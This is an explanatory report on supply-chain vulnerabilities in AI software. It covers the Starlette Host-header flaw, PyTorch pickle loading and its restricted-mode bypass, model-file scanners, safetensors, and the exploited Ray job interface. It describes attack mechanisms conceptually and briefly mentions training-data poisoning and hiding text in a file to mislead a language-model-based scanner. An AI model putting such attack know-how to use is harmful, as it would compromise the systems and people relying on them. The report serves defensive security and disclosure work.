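# Known vulnerabilities in the third-party components of AI systems: supplier checks, disclosure and security by design

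## What AI systems are built from, and how a vulnerability becomes known

An AI system is software built around a trained model. The *provider* is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider has usually written only a small part of the software. The rest consists of third-party components: libraries, model files, datasets, tools and hosted services. A *supplier* is whoever makes, maintains or runs one of these components, and may be a large company such as Nvidia or a single volunteer.

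A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A product can inherit one from any component it contains, often without the provider's knowledge. A vulnerability becomes a *known vulnerability* once a public database records it or someone reports it to the party concerned. Providers and attackers can both look up recorded vulnerabilities, so the risk of an attack depends largely on who acts on the entry first.

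### The parts of an ordinary AI product

Suppose a small software firm sells insurers an assistant that answers customers' questions from policy documents and can open a claim. The assistant might be built from the parts below.

| Part | What it does | Typical suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produced, which determine the model's answers | AI developers that publish weights for download, such as Alibaba or Mistral |
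| Training libraries | Adapt the model to the firm's own examples | The PyTorch project (begun at Meta), Google (TensorFlow) |
| Serving software | Loads the model and answers requests over a network | Open-source projects such as vLLM, and the web frameworks beneath them |
| Data | Examples for training, documents for looking up answers | Public collections, data vendors, the insurers themselves |
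| Agent tools | Let the model act, for instance by opening a claim | Software companies and volunteers, often through servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools |
| Cloud services | Rented computers, or access to another company's model | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Hardware and its software | Carries out the calculations | Nvidia (with its CUDA software), AMD (with ROCm) |

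Many firms buy several of these parts in one package. Red Hat, an American software company, sells a platform called OpenShift AI and a separate AI Inference Server. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists the parts of both products that a single flaw affected, which also shows what the products are built from: PyTorch in versions for Nvidia and AMD chips, TensorFlow, and vLLM. Red Hat is *downstream* of the vLLM project, because it builds on vLLM's work, and *upstream* of the small firm that buys the package.

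Other components mainly connect AI systems to further suppliers. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, passes requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's cloud, according to Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV*. An intruder who takes over the gateway can steal the access keys to all of these services.

Components also have components of their own. Both vLLM and LiteLLM use FastAPI, a framework for web services in the Python language, and FastAPI in turn rests on a smaller toolkit called Starlette. SecWest's *BadHost* adds many MCP servers, evaluation dashboards and model-management pages to the software that inherits Starlette this way. A firm that picked vLLM never picked Starlette, but it has Starlette all the same. (A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components and versions, brings such indirect parts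 to light.)

### One flaw, from discovery to the exploited list

The flaw in Red Hat's packages came from Starlette. Every web request carries a path, which identifies the page or function the user wants, and a Host header, which names the site. Starlette used the path to decide which function to run. It also rebuilt the full web address for the application to use, but inserted the Host header without checking that it was a valid name. An attacker could craft a request so that the rebuilt address pointed to a different page from the original path. If an application's access check relied on the rebuilt address, the check could approve a harmless-looking page while the server ran a function reserved for administrators.

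The security firm X41 D-Sec found the problem in Starlette on 27 January 2026. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) explains that the firm was auditing other software, vLLM, in a project managed by OSTIF, a non-profit organisation. X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026) gives the later dates. On 4 February the firm contacted Starlette's maintainer privately, with a working demonstration. The maintainer replied the next day, proposed a patch on 1 March and released it on 21 May as version 1.0.1. X41 D-Sec published its advisory on 22 May.

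In this procedure, called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The delay protects users only while nobody else knows of the flaw, and in this case somebody else did. In *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, nic-lovin (2026) describes reporting the same flaw in February, at about the same time as X41 D-Sec. Since the two found it independently within weeks of each other, an attacker could also have found it, and would not have told the maintainer.

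SecWest and OSTIF disagree about whether 106 days from report to patch was too long. SecWest complains that the proposed patch went unreleased for nearly three months and then came out "quietly", with no warning to the many downstream projects. OSTIF defends the maintainer, citing the many other security reports that open-source projects face in 2026. It argues that without a patch in Starlette, thousands of projects would each have had to protect themselves. Both accounts can be right, because the patch spared downstream projects that work, but the maintainer had no practical way to tell them about it.

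GitHub, the code-hosting company, assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-48710, and the public record appeared on 26 May. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a catalogue number that lets researchers, suppliers and customers be sure they are referring to the same flaw.

Next came a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) runs from 0 to 10, and the maintainer's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-86qp-5c8j-p5mr* (2026) reproduces, puts the flaw at 6.5, or "moderate". Version 3.1 of the system reaches that figure by adding two parts. The first measures how easy an attack is:

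Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The four factors after the constant stand for an attack that works over a network, is simple, needs no account and needs no action by a user. Each is the highest value available. The other part measures harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, here "low", "low" and "none":

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0)] ≈ 2.51

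The sum is 6.401, which the rules round up to 6.5. If "high" (0.56) replaces "low" in both places, the same formula gives 9.1, which counts as critical.

The flaw's severity is disputed because two entries in the scoring form depend on whether the scorer considers Starlette alone or also the applications that use it. Starlette itself only reports a wrong address, but depending on what an application does with that address, the damage can extend to control of the server. OSTIF thinks the official rating "severely understates" the danger downstream, and SecWest reports that the discoverers consider the flaw critical. In its own advisory, however, X41 D-Sec gave it a 7, the bottom of the "high" band. That score uses the newer CVSS version 4.0, which rates the vulnerable component and the systems behind it separately. X41 D-Sec entered no harm to Starlette and high harm to those systems, which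 seems a more accurate description of a flaw in a shared library.

The last stage is evidence of real attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). MITRE's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026) records that on 27 May CISA assessed exploitation of the Starlette flaw as "none". In the meantime, researchers at the security firm Horizon3.ai combined the flaw with one in LiteLLM that let a user with an account run commands on the server. Open Source For You reports that with the Starlette flaw added, the attacker no longer needed an account. CISA added the Starlette flaw to its catalogue on 2 September, 104 days after the patch. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers this and six other additions, with LiteLLM again among the affected products.

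A catalogue date marks when CISA accepted the evidence, but attacks may start much earlier. Attackers targeted a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, within 20 hours of its disclosure in March 2026, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*.

### What each database does

The CVE programme gives each vulnerability one record, with a number and a short description. Companies, projects and public bodies authorised as numbering authorities assign the numbers, each within its own field, as GitHub did for Starlette. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counts 510 of these authorities in 42 countries. Since November 2025, ENISA has also recruited, trained and supervised numbering authorities in Europe, in coordination with CISA and with MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the programme.

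The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds detail to CVE records, mainly severity scores and lists of affected products. Many scanning tools depend on this detail to match a flaw to the software on a machine. The database can no longer keep pace with submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), the US standards institute that operates it. NIST added detail to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any previous year, but the backlog still grew. Since 15 April 2026, it has given priority to three groups of flaws, listed in Tenable's *NVD cuts CVE enrichment*: those in CISA's exploited catalogue, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software that meets an official definition of "critical". Other flaws still get an entry, but NIST does not schedule them for analysis. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity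 score where the numbering authority has already given one. For an AI provider that uses dozens of small open-source libraries, an NVD entry with no product list may therefore mean only that nobody has analysed the flaw yet.

The European Vulnerability Database (EUVD) collects vulnerability information from other sources. According to ENISA's *Consult the European Vulnerability Database to enhance your digital security*, it automatically imports CVE data, suppliers' advisories and CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and adds alerts and guidance from national response teams. It has separate views for critical flaws, exploited flaws and flaws whose disclosure European teams coordinated. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (2026), an empirical study, covered 1,510 exploited and 1,291 European-coordinated entries, all of which had CVE identifiers. In those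 two categories, at least, the EUVD supplements the shared CVE catalogue rather than competing with it.

CISA's exploited catalogue is much smaller and is meant for setting priorities. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that CISA launched it in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to patch the listed flaws by fixed dates. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive that requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, lists the four factors that decide the order: whether the system is open to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the exploited catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. The CVSS score is not one of these factors. For Starlette, the agencies' deadline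 was 16 September. The directive does not bind private companies, but they can use the same factors to set their own priorities.

### Present or exploitable

A database entry shows that a version of a component is vulnerable, but not whether an attacker can use the flaw in a particular product. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48710* assesses this product by product. OpenShift Lightspeed, an assistant for system administrators, contains Starlette, but it checks users' identity by another method and uses the rebuilt address only for statistics and response headers. Some training packages contain Starlette only because they include MLflow, a tool for recording training results. In these packages, MLflow sends data out and accepts no requests. In another package, nothing can reach the vulnerable code. Red Hat rates the impact on all of these as low. A second Starlette flaw from 2026 works only on Windows,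 so Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48818* lists the company's products as unaffected.

Such judgements prevent a lot of unnecessary patching, but they hold only for the set-up the supplier assumed. Red Hat's reasoning for another product, Satellite, relies partly on its services sitting behind a reverse proxy, an intermediary server that can reject malformed requests. SecWest points out that research and test systems for AI frequently run without one, so a library that is harmless in the supplier's recommended installation can be exploitable on a laboratory machine.

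Scanners that rely on version numbers can raise false alarms and miss real vulnerabilities. The official fix is Starlette 1.0.1, but Debian's *CVE-2026-48710* shows that Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, repaired its older packages, including one numbered 0.46.1. A scanner that compares only the main version number will wrongly flag those packages. It can also miss vulnerable copies of Starlette, because AI software often ships with its own bundled copy. OSTIF warns that a list of the packages on the host machine will not reveal those copies, and that operators have to inspect and rebuild each bundle.

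### Conventional and AI-specific vulnerabilities

The Starlette flaw is a *conventional vulnerability*, an ordinary mistake in handling web requests. It doesn't involve a model and would endanger an online shop in the same way. An *AI-specific vulnerability* comes from how a model learns or responds. In data poisoning, a standard example, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the finished model gives the results the attacker wants. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023), in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, note that machine learning can require too much data for anyone to check its quality by hand.

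The same paper argues that AI is essentially software, so existing software security measures carry over to it with some guidance. It adds that existing standards seem not to cover tracing data and AI components back to their origin. This gap can make repairs harder. A provider can replace Starlette 1.0.0 with 1.0.1 in an afternoon. After a poisoning attack, however, there may be no corrected version to install. The provider then has to find the bad examples, remove them and retrain the model, which is hard without a record of where the data came from.

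### Whom to tell

News of a flaw has to go *upstream* to the maintainer, the one party who can repair the component for everybody, as X41 D-Sec's message of 4 February did. It also has to go *downstream* to customers and dependent projects, who need to know whether they are affected and what to do. Red Hat tells its customers through product-by-product notices. For Starlette, the general advisory was not enough. Users were slow to install the new version, so OSTIF published a fuller account, and Amazon Web Services helped pay for the work of finding and notifying affected projects, which is help that volunteers seldom have.

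News of a vulnerability also goes to authorities, who can warn others and look for wider attacks. In the European Union, this is now partly a legal duty. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities through a central platform, with a first warning within 24 hours, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

### Security by design and secure by default

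*Security by design* means planning protection into a system from the start, instead of adding it after flaws appear. *Secure by default* means delivering a product in a safe configuration, so that users are protected without changing any settings. Both ideas are old, but their current official form dates from April 2023, when CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI issued joint guidance with the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies' main demand was that software makers, not their customers, should carry most of the burden of security. A revised edition with more signatories replaced the guidance in October 2023. The following month, the British and American agencies and their partners published separate guidelines for the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems.

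Langflow is an example of a tool with an unsafe default. HackerNoon's *CVE-2026-33017 Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow's Public Flow Endpoint Explained*, written by the person who found the vulnerability, notes that the tool came with automatic login switched on. This gave any visitor an administrator's rights, so users who kept the default settings were exposed. A safer product would have required a password from the first start and let users turn that protection off.

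Starlette's repair is an example of security by design. Application developers could have avoided the flaw by basing their access checks on the original path, and OSTIF still recommends this as the durable fix, but it requires every developer to know about the problem. Since version 1.0.1, Starlette has checked the Host header itself and ignored it if malformed. This protects applications even if their developers have never heard of the problem, provided they install the update.

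## Model files that can run code: the PyTorch loading flaw of 2025

Many model files can harm the computer that opens them, even though model weights are only numbers. PyTorch, the main library for building and running models, saves them by default in a format that also contains instructions, which the computer carries out when it opens the file.

### Why loading a model can run a program

The format, pickle, is Python's built-in way of writing an object to disk and rebuilding it later. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a pickle file is in effect a small program. An interpreter runs its instructions one by one. Most are harmless, such as those that create a list, but a few can import almost any Python function and call it with arguments from the file. Ordinary models use these instructions too, because some objects need a particular function to rebuild them. An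 attacker can use the same instructions to import a function that runs operating-system commands. The attacker's code runs while the file is loading, before the model has produced any output, and has the same rights as the program that opened the file.

Storing a model's weights does not require a format that can run code. According to *Serialization semantics*, part of PyTorch's documentation, a saved model is normally a ZIP archive that holds the numbers in data files and a separate pickle file that describes how to put them back together. The danger lies in the pickle file, because loading it can run code.

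Security researchers have warned about pickle since at least 2011. On Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, they have found files that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the machine. Attackers can also be insiders. *BC-Breaking Change*, by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, cites an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's training runs, partly by hiding code in saved models.

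### The restricted mode and its gap

In November 2022, PyTorch 1.13 introduced `weights_only`, a setting that makes loading pickle files safer. It uses a modified interpreter that can't import anything and can call only a short list of functions, which covers what ordinary weights need. If a file requires anything else, loading stops with an error. At first, users had to turn the setting on themselves, but PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6, which came out on 29 January 2025 according to Weekly Project News.

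Around then, a researcher named Ji'an Zhou found a way past the restriction. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) reproduces the project's own advisory on the flaw, CVE-2025-32434, with a publication date of 18 April 2025. It lists all versions up to 2.5.1 as affected and 2.6.0 as fixed. The advisory gives almost no technical detail, but it explains that the flaw mattered because people who knew normal loading was unsafe had chosen the restricted mode for protection.

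Three days after the advisory, Hanwate (2025) opened a bug report for Fedora, a version of Linux, titled *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch*. In it, Alexander Lent explains that PyTorch still accepted an old file format based on tar archives, which it could load only in the unsafe way. PyTorch therefore loaded these files unsafely even with the restricted mode on. The repair adds a check that blocks this. Files in the old format were never checked against the list of permitted functions, so the list itself was not at fault. This problem is common when developers add protection to an existing format, because they have to find and guard every old route to the dangerous code.

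Debian's *CVE-2025-32434* traces the fix to the seventh release candidate of version 2.6.0, so users received the fix and the new default together. The advisory came 79 days after the release, compared with one day for Starlette. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) shows that GitHub reserved the CVE number only on 8 April. Providers that installed the new version promptly were therefore protected before the advisory appeared, while those that waited for a security alert stayed exposed for eleven weeks. During that time, anyone could compare the old and new source code and notice the added check.

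A year later Zhou found another flaw in the restricted mode, CVE-2026-24747, this time in the modified interpreter itself. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the interpreter did not properly check what kind of object some instructions acted on, or whether the amount of data matched the size declared in the file. A crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0, announced in PyTorch (2026), fixed the flaw six days before the advisory came out on 27 January 2026. The documentation still warns that memory corruption "might still be possible" in restricted mode, and that the mode does not protect against files designed to crash the program.

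The severity scores for these flaws differ more than the flaws themselves do. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) shows a score of 9.3 from GitHub under CVSS version 4.0, and later notices from IBM give 9.8 under version 3.1. Both scores assume that the attack needs no action by a user. The 2026 flaw scored 8.8 because its scorers assumed that a user has to open the file. In the version 3.1 formula, that one entry changes the last factor from 0.85 to 0.62, which lowers exploitability from 3.89, the figure for Starlette, to 2.84:

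Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

With an impact of 5.87 in both cases, the score drops from 9.8 to 8.8.

The right assumption depends on the product. An engineer who downloads a model by hand takes an action, but a service that automatically loads its customers' files requires no such action.

### How the flaw passed into other software

The serving software vLLM downloads model files from Hugging Face and loads them with PyTorch. On 27 January 2025 its developers disclosed that it loaded them without the restricted mode. GitLab's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025) scores the flaw at 7.5. The developers fixed it in version 0.7.0 by turning the mode on. But vLLM's installation instructions called for PyTorch 2.5.1, in which the restricted mode still had its gap, so a malicious model could still run code on the server.

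The vLLM project disclosed this on 23 April, five days after PyTorch's advisory. GitHub Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass* (2025) rates the new flaw 9.8 and lists vLLM 0.8.0, which moved to PyTorch 2.6.0, as the fixed version. It classifies the flaw under CWE-1395, dependence on a vulnerable third-party component.

This second advisory has no CVE number of its own. In May 2026, GitLab still advised users, in its entry for the original number, to upgrade to "version 0.7.0 or above". A provider that looked up only that number would have concluded that 0.7.0 was safe. Checking the source code would not have helped much either. Rule *B614* in Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for security mistakes, lists the restricted mode as a safe alternative to normal loading. That advice is sound only with a recent version of PyTorch, and the rule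 checks how a program calls PyTorch, not which version is installed.

Other projects have had similar problems with PyTorch's defaults. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, had a training function that did not turn on the restricted mode. OSV's *CVE-2026-1839* records that this was dangerous only with PyTorch versions before 2.6, where the old default still applied.

Newer versions of PyTorch can also introduce problems. By default, PyTorch 2.8.0 no longer checks sparse tensors (arrays that store only their non-zero entries). Some versions of vLLM accepted these tensors in users' requests, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) explains that a malformed one could crash the server or possibly run code on it. The attacker did not need to get a model file onto the server. A provider that updates PyTorch to fix one vulnerability also has to read the release notes for changed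 defaults.

Companies and volunteer projects further downstream took very different amounts of time to respond:

- Ultralytics' *Community Notice*, a forum post by a company that makes image-recognition models, told users to update PyTorch, or else to assess their own risk, and to load weights only from trusted sources.
- IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 19 June announced a fix for watsonx Code Assistant, a programming assistant.
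- IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 5 December covered a part of Maximo, its software for managing industrial equipment, which still contained PyTorch 2.2.0.
- Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434* states that none of the company's currently supported products is affected.
- Debian's long-term support team repaired Debian 11 on 1 December 2025, as Leidert (2025), in *Debian LTS Advisory DLA-4389-1*, announced. Debian still lists the newer Debian 12 as vulnerable and calls the flaw a "minor issue" there.
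- For Fedora 42, Lent proposed a fix on 25 December 2025, eight months after the bug report.

IBM cautions that a bulletin's date does not show when the company learned of a flaw, since it also issues bulletins when it discovers an old component in a product. But such late discoveries are a problem too, because a company that doesn't know it ships PyTorch 2.2.0 can't warn anyone about it. This is one reason for the component lists discussed two sections later.

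### How many public models still use pickle

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years. They included only repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and identified pickle files by their extension. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained at least one pickle file. Repositories that offered only pickle files together had over 400 million downloads a month.

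*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined newer models, in 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. Of these repositories, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files. The study also tested files whose format was uncertain and found 580 that had a suspicious extension but did not need pickle.

Kellas and colleagues counted old repositories as well as new ones, so the difference between 45% and 9% does not measure a fall over one year. The low figure for new repositories still suggests that most publishers have moved away from pickle. Some large organisations have not. The most popular pickle file in the newer sample came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

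Many old pickle files also remain online next to safer copies of the same model. Even when a developer releases a model in a safe format, others often adapt it and publish the result with pickle files added. Kellas and colleagues saw this with adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

### Scanning the files

A scanner inspects a model file for dangerous instructions, usually without running the file. Some scanners flag functions on a forbidden list, while others flag any function that isn't on a permitted list. Hugging Face scans uploads with PickleScan and displays the result on the model's page.

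The two research teams tested several scanners on models they had classified as harmless or malicious. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless files that the tool flagged, and the second is the share of malicious files that it missed.

| Scanner | Kellas and colleagues: 252 harmless, 84 malicious | Qin and colleagues: 959 harmless, 92 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 6.3% / 10.7% | 4.9% / 8.4% |
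| ModelTracer | 0% / 47.6% | Not tested |
| PickleScan | Not tested | 28.7% / 0% |
| Fickling | Not tested | 99.5% / 1.2% |
| DITTO | Not tested | 0.7% / 0% |

ModelScan missed some files because they used functions that were not on its forbidden list, and others because they fetched further code while loading. A longer list would catch more of the first group, but it would also produce more false alarms, because the same function can be harmless in one model and malicious in another. Fickling permits so few functions that it flagged nearly every harmless model.

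PickleScan's 0% looks better than it is because Qin and colleagues calculated error rates only for files that a scanner could read. None of the three existing scanners they tested could read seven malicious files with unusual packaging, but PyTorch or another framework would have opened those files and run the code inside. A provider that uses PickleScan is protected from such files only if it refuses to load them, so the safe policy is to reject any file that has no scan result.

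Both tests may also overstate how well the scanners work, because they leave out malicious files that no scanner has ever caught. Of the 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues used, 82 came from earlier research that had found them with scanners, and Qin and colleagues reused most of the same collection.

False alarms are also harmful, because people learn to ignore warnings. Among the newer models on Hugging Face, 8,859 files had a scan result. The site marked 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files and found them all harmless.

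Their own scanner, DITTO, is meant to solve this by tracing what a file would do and using a language model to judge whether the behaviour looks like normal loading. It made few mistakes with its default language model, but its accuracy depends heavily on which model is used. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. An attacker might also hide text in a file to mislead the language model. This didn't work in one preliminary test, which is encouraging but not much evidence.

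### Restricting what a file can do

A restricted loader blocks anything outside its allowlist, so it doesn't have to judge whether a file is malicious. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, PyTorch's restricted mode stopped all 84 malicious files but also rejected 95 of the 252 harmless ones. In their larger survey of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 (15.4%) held at least one file that the mode would reject.

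This creates pressure to turn the protection off. For example, the text-analysis library flair disables the restricted mode in its own loading function because its models need functions not on PyTorch's list. Someone who follows flair's instructions may never notice that it is off. A provider can force the mode on for every library with PyTorch's `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` setting, but then flair's models will no longer load.

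Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that analyses a library's source code and writes a separate list of permitted functions for that library's models. It also stopped all the malicious files and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's mode. Its developers acknowledge that an attacker might still combine permitted functions to do harm, although they knew of no such attack.

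### Signing the files

A digital signature lets users check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and signs it with a private key. The user computes the hash again and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If someone has altered even one byte, the check fails. A published hash without a signature gives part of this protection. ETSI EN 304 223, the European baseline standard for AI security, requires developers to publish hashes of their model components.

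Signing would help against an attacker who replaces a well-known model on a download server or a company's internal mirror. It would also help users follow the advice to load files only from "trusted sources", since without signatures they have to judge by the name on a web page. But a valid signature doesn't make a file safe. An attacker can publish a malicious model under a new name and sign it correctly. An insider like the one at ByteDance could tamper with a model before the company signs it. And a signed file in the old tar format would have got past PyTorch's restricted mode just as an unsigned one would.

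### Replacing the format

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a format that holds only the weights. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a program that reads it has nothing to execute. Independent auditors have examined its security, and Kellas and colleagues describe it as secure. GGUF, a 2023 format that many people use to run language models on their own computers, also stores data in a fixed layout.

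The safetensors format is a fairly pure example of security by design, because its designers left dangerous functions out of it. PyTorch's developers had to find every route by which a pickle file could reach such a function, and they missed one. A program that reads safetensors can still contain ordinary bugs, for instance in how it handles a malformed header, but an attacker would need to find one first.

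Safetensors has joined the PyTorch Foundation, according to Pyrastra's *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*. But PyTorch's own save function still writes pickle by default, so developers who don't choose another format will keep producing pickle files.

Some models are also hard to convert because they store complex Python objects along with their weights. Safetensors cannot store those objects, so they must come from elsewhere, usually a library's code, which the provider must check like any other software. Safetensors also does not protect against poisoned training data, because a model stores harmful behaviour it has learned in its weights, just as it stores everything else it has learned. A provider that depends on an old pickle model can limit the danger by opening it once on an isolated machine, converting the weights and deploying only the converted file.

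## When the maker disputes the vulnerability: Ray and CVE-2023-48022

PyTorch's developers agreed that a model file should not be able to run code in the restricted mode, and they fixed the flaw. But the maker of Ray, a tool that many companies use to train and run AI models, denied that there was a vulnerability. Attackers still took over Ray servers, and many security scanners gave no warning.

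### A job interface without a login

Ray is open-source software that divides a Python program among a group of computers, called a cluster. Developers use it for large models, which often don't fit in the memory of one machine. One machine in the cluster, the head node, assigns work to the others. The company Anyscale maintains Ray and sells a hosted version. Oligo Security, a company that has investigated attacks on Ray, cites Anyscale's statement that Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use the software.

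Users control a Ray cluster through a web dashboard and a job interface that receives the programs they want to run. In 2023 neither required a password. On 27 November 2023 the security firm Bishop Fox published an advisory on three critical flaws in Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. According to TechTarget, Bishop Fox consultant Berenice Flores Garcia warned that the missing login, tracked as CVE-2023-48022, let strangers submit and delete jobs, read sensitive information and gain control of every machine in the cluster.

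Together with two other finders, Bishop Fox had reported five flaws. Anyscale fixed four and left the missing login as it was.

### Anyscale's case

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why the company disputes the vulnerability. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so its security boundary lies outside the cluster. The surrounding network has to keep outsiders out, because Ray will run code from anyone who can reach the cluster.

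Anyscale applied the same reasoning to a flaw that it did fix. A malformed web address could make the dashboard run code. Anyscale called this a bug but not a vulnerability, because anyone able to send that address could already run the same code through the dashboard. It did not consider the missing login a bug at all.

The company also feared that adding a login would provide only a "facade of security", because users would rely on it and neglect their networks. But it accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

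By April 2024, Ray's security page warned users that anybody who could reach certain ports could run code on the cluster. It added that Ray makes heavy use of pickle, the format behind the PyTorch flaw, to pass objects around. This partly supports Anyscale's argument, since adding a login only to the job interface would have left other ways in.

### The case against the default

Oligo Security's main objection is that the people who install Ray are experts in AI, not in network security. Industry experts it spoke to had never heard of the job interface or the CVE. Ray's guide for Kubernetes, a common system for running software on many machines, also encouraged users to let the dashboard accept connections on every network address. If no firewall blocks those connections, the dashboard is open to the internet. A user who followed the guide could therefore break the security rule stated elsewhere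 in the project's instructions.

Anyscale was right that a login can't replace an isolated network, but its worry about false confidence applies to users who would otherwise have isolated their clusters properly. Even a simple login, switched on by default, would have helped users who had left a cluster open by mistake and had no other protection. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require many products to have secure defaults.

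Both sides can cite the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability, which includes behaviour that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Anyscale can point to Ray's explicit policy of trusting everyone who reaches the cluster, while its critics can point to almost any computer owner's implicit policy that strangers may not run programs on the machine.

### What the label "disputed" does

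When an authoritative source, such as the maker, contests a vulnerability, the CVE programme can mark the record as disputed and add a note giving the reason. The programme doesn't decide who is right. An older CVE Program guide, *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, explains that one person's vulnerability may be "another person's intended functionality". The record stays public, and programme members who display it must show the label and the note. For Ray, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) gives Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is intended only for strictly controlled networks.

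Scanners differ in how they treat disputed records. In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that many ignored them and that OSV, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, did not contain the Ray flaw. OSV has since added the flaw, and its entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), marks it as disputed. GitLab's database, which supplies GitLab's own scanner, rates the flaw 9.8 and lists no available solution. One tool may therefore raise a critical alert about a Ray installation while another reports nothing.

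Vulnerability databases also differ on which versions of Ray are affected. The NVD description names only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the versions in Bishop Fox's advisory, while GitLab lists versions up to 2.49.2. Ray had no authentication before 2.52.0, and for months afterwards users had to switch it on themselves. A scanner that relies on either list could therefore pass a newer version that behaves the same way.

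Scanner makers have a reason to filter out disputed records, but doing so saves little work. SecurityBrief covers a report that criticises the CVE system for producing "noise", partly because the programme rarely removes entries that maintainers question. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by the CVE Board member Tod Beardsley, counted 120 disputed records among the 40,480 with 2025 CVE numbers, about 0.3%. Few of them will concern any one provider's components, so the provider can read those individually.

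Most disputes are also never resolved. Beardsley found only 18 records from 2025 that the programme had rejected after someone disputed them. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the board recognises that its policy still has problems with permanently disputed records.

### The attacks

Oligo Security published its first report on 26 March 2024, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. Its researchers could watch the attacks because they too had access to the exposed dashboards, and they found the attackers' commands in the dashboards' job histories. The earliest commands dated from 5 September 2023, twelve weeks before the CVE record appeared, so at least some attackers had not needed Bishop Fox's advisory.

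The attackers mainly wanted computing power. On most of the clusters that Oligo Security identified, they had installed software to mine cryptocurrency or to control the machines remotely. The job histories also showed them copying files of hashed passwords.

It is less clear what else the attackers took. The compromised machines held database passwords, keys to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Oligo Security showed that attackers could have used these credentials, but not that they did. The potential harm was still serious. With a company's Hugging Face token, for example, an attacker could replace the company's published models with malicious files, which everyone downloading the models would then receive.

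*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), published by the same company on 18 November 2025, reported a second campaign, in which different attackers had used the same weakness, possibly since September 2024. The attackers ran their software on every machine in a cluster through Ray's own scheduling functions, and used captured clusters to search for new victims. They often took only about 60% of the processing power to avoid notice. They also removed rival criminals' mining software and installed a tool for overloading websites. The comments and structure of the attack code suggested that a language model had written parts of it.

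This time the researchers could also follow the attackers' code, which was in a public repository on GitLab. GitLab removed it on 5 November after a report from Oligo Security. The attackers moved to GitHub within days. When GitHub blocked their account on 17 November, they opened another within two hours.

The second campaign also exposed data. The attackers stole login details for a company's production database. One compromised server was connected to a network drive with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets.

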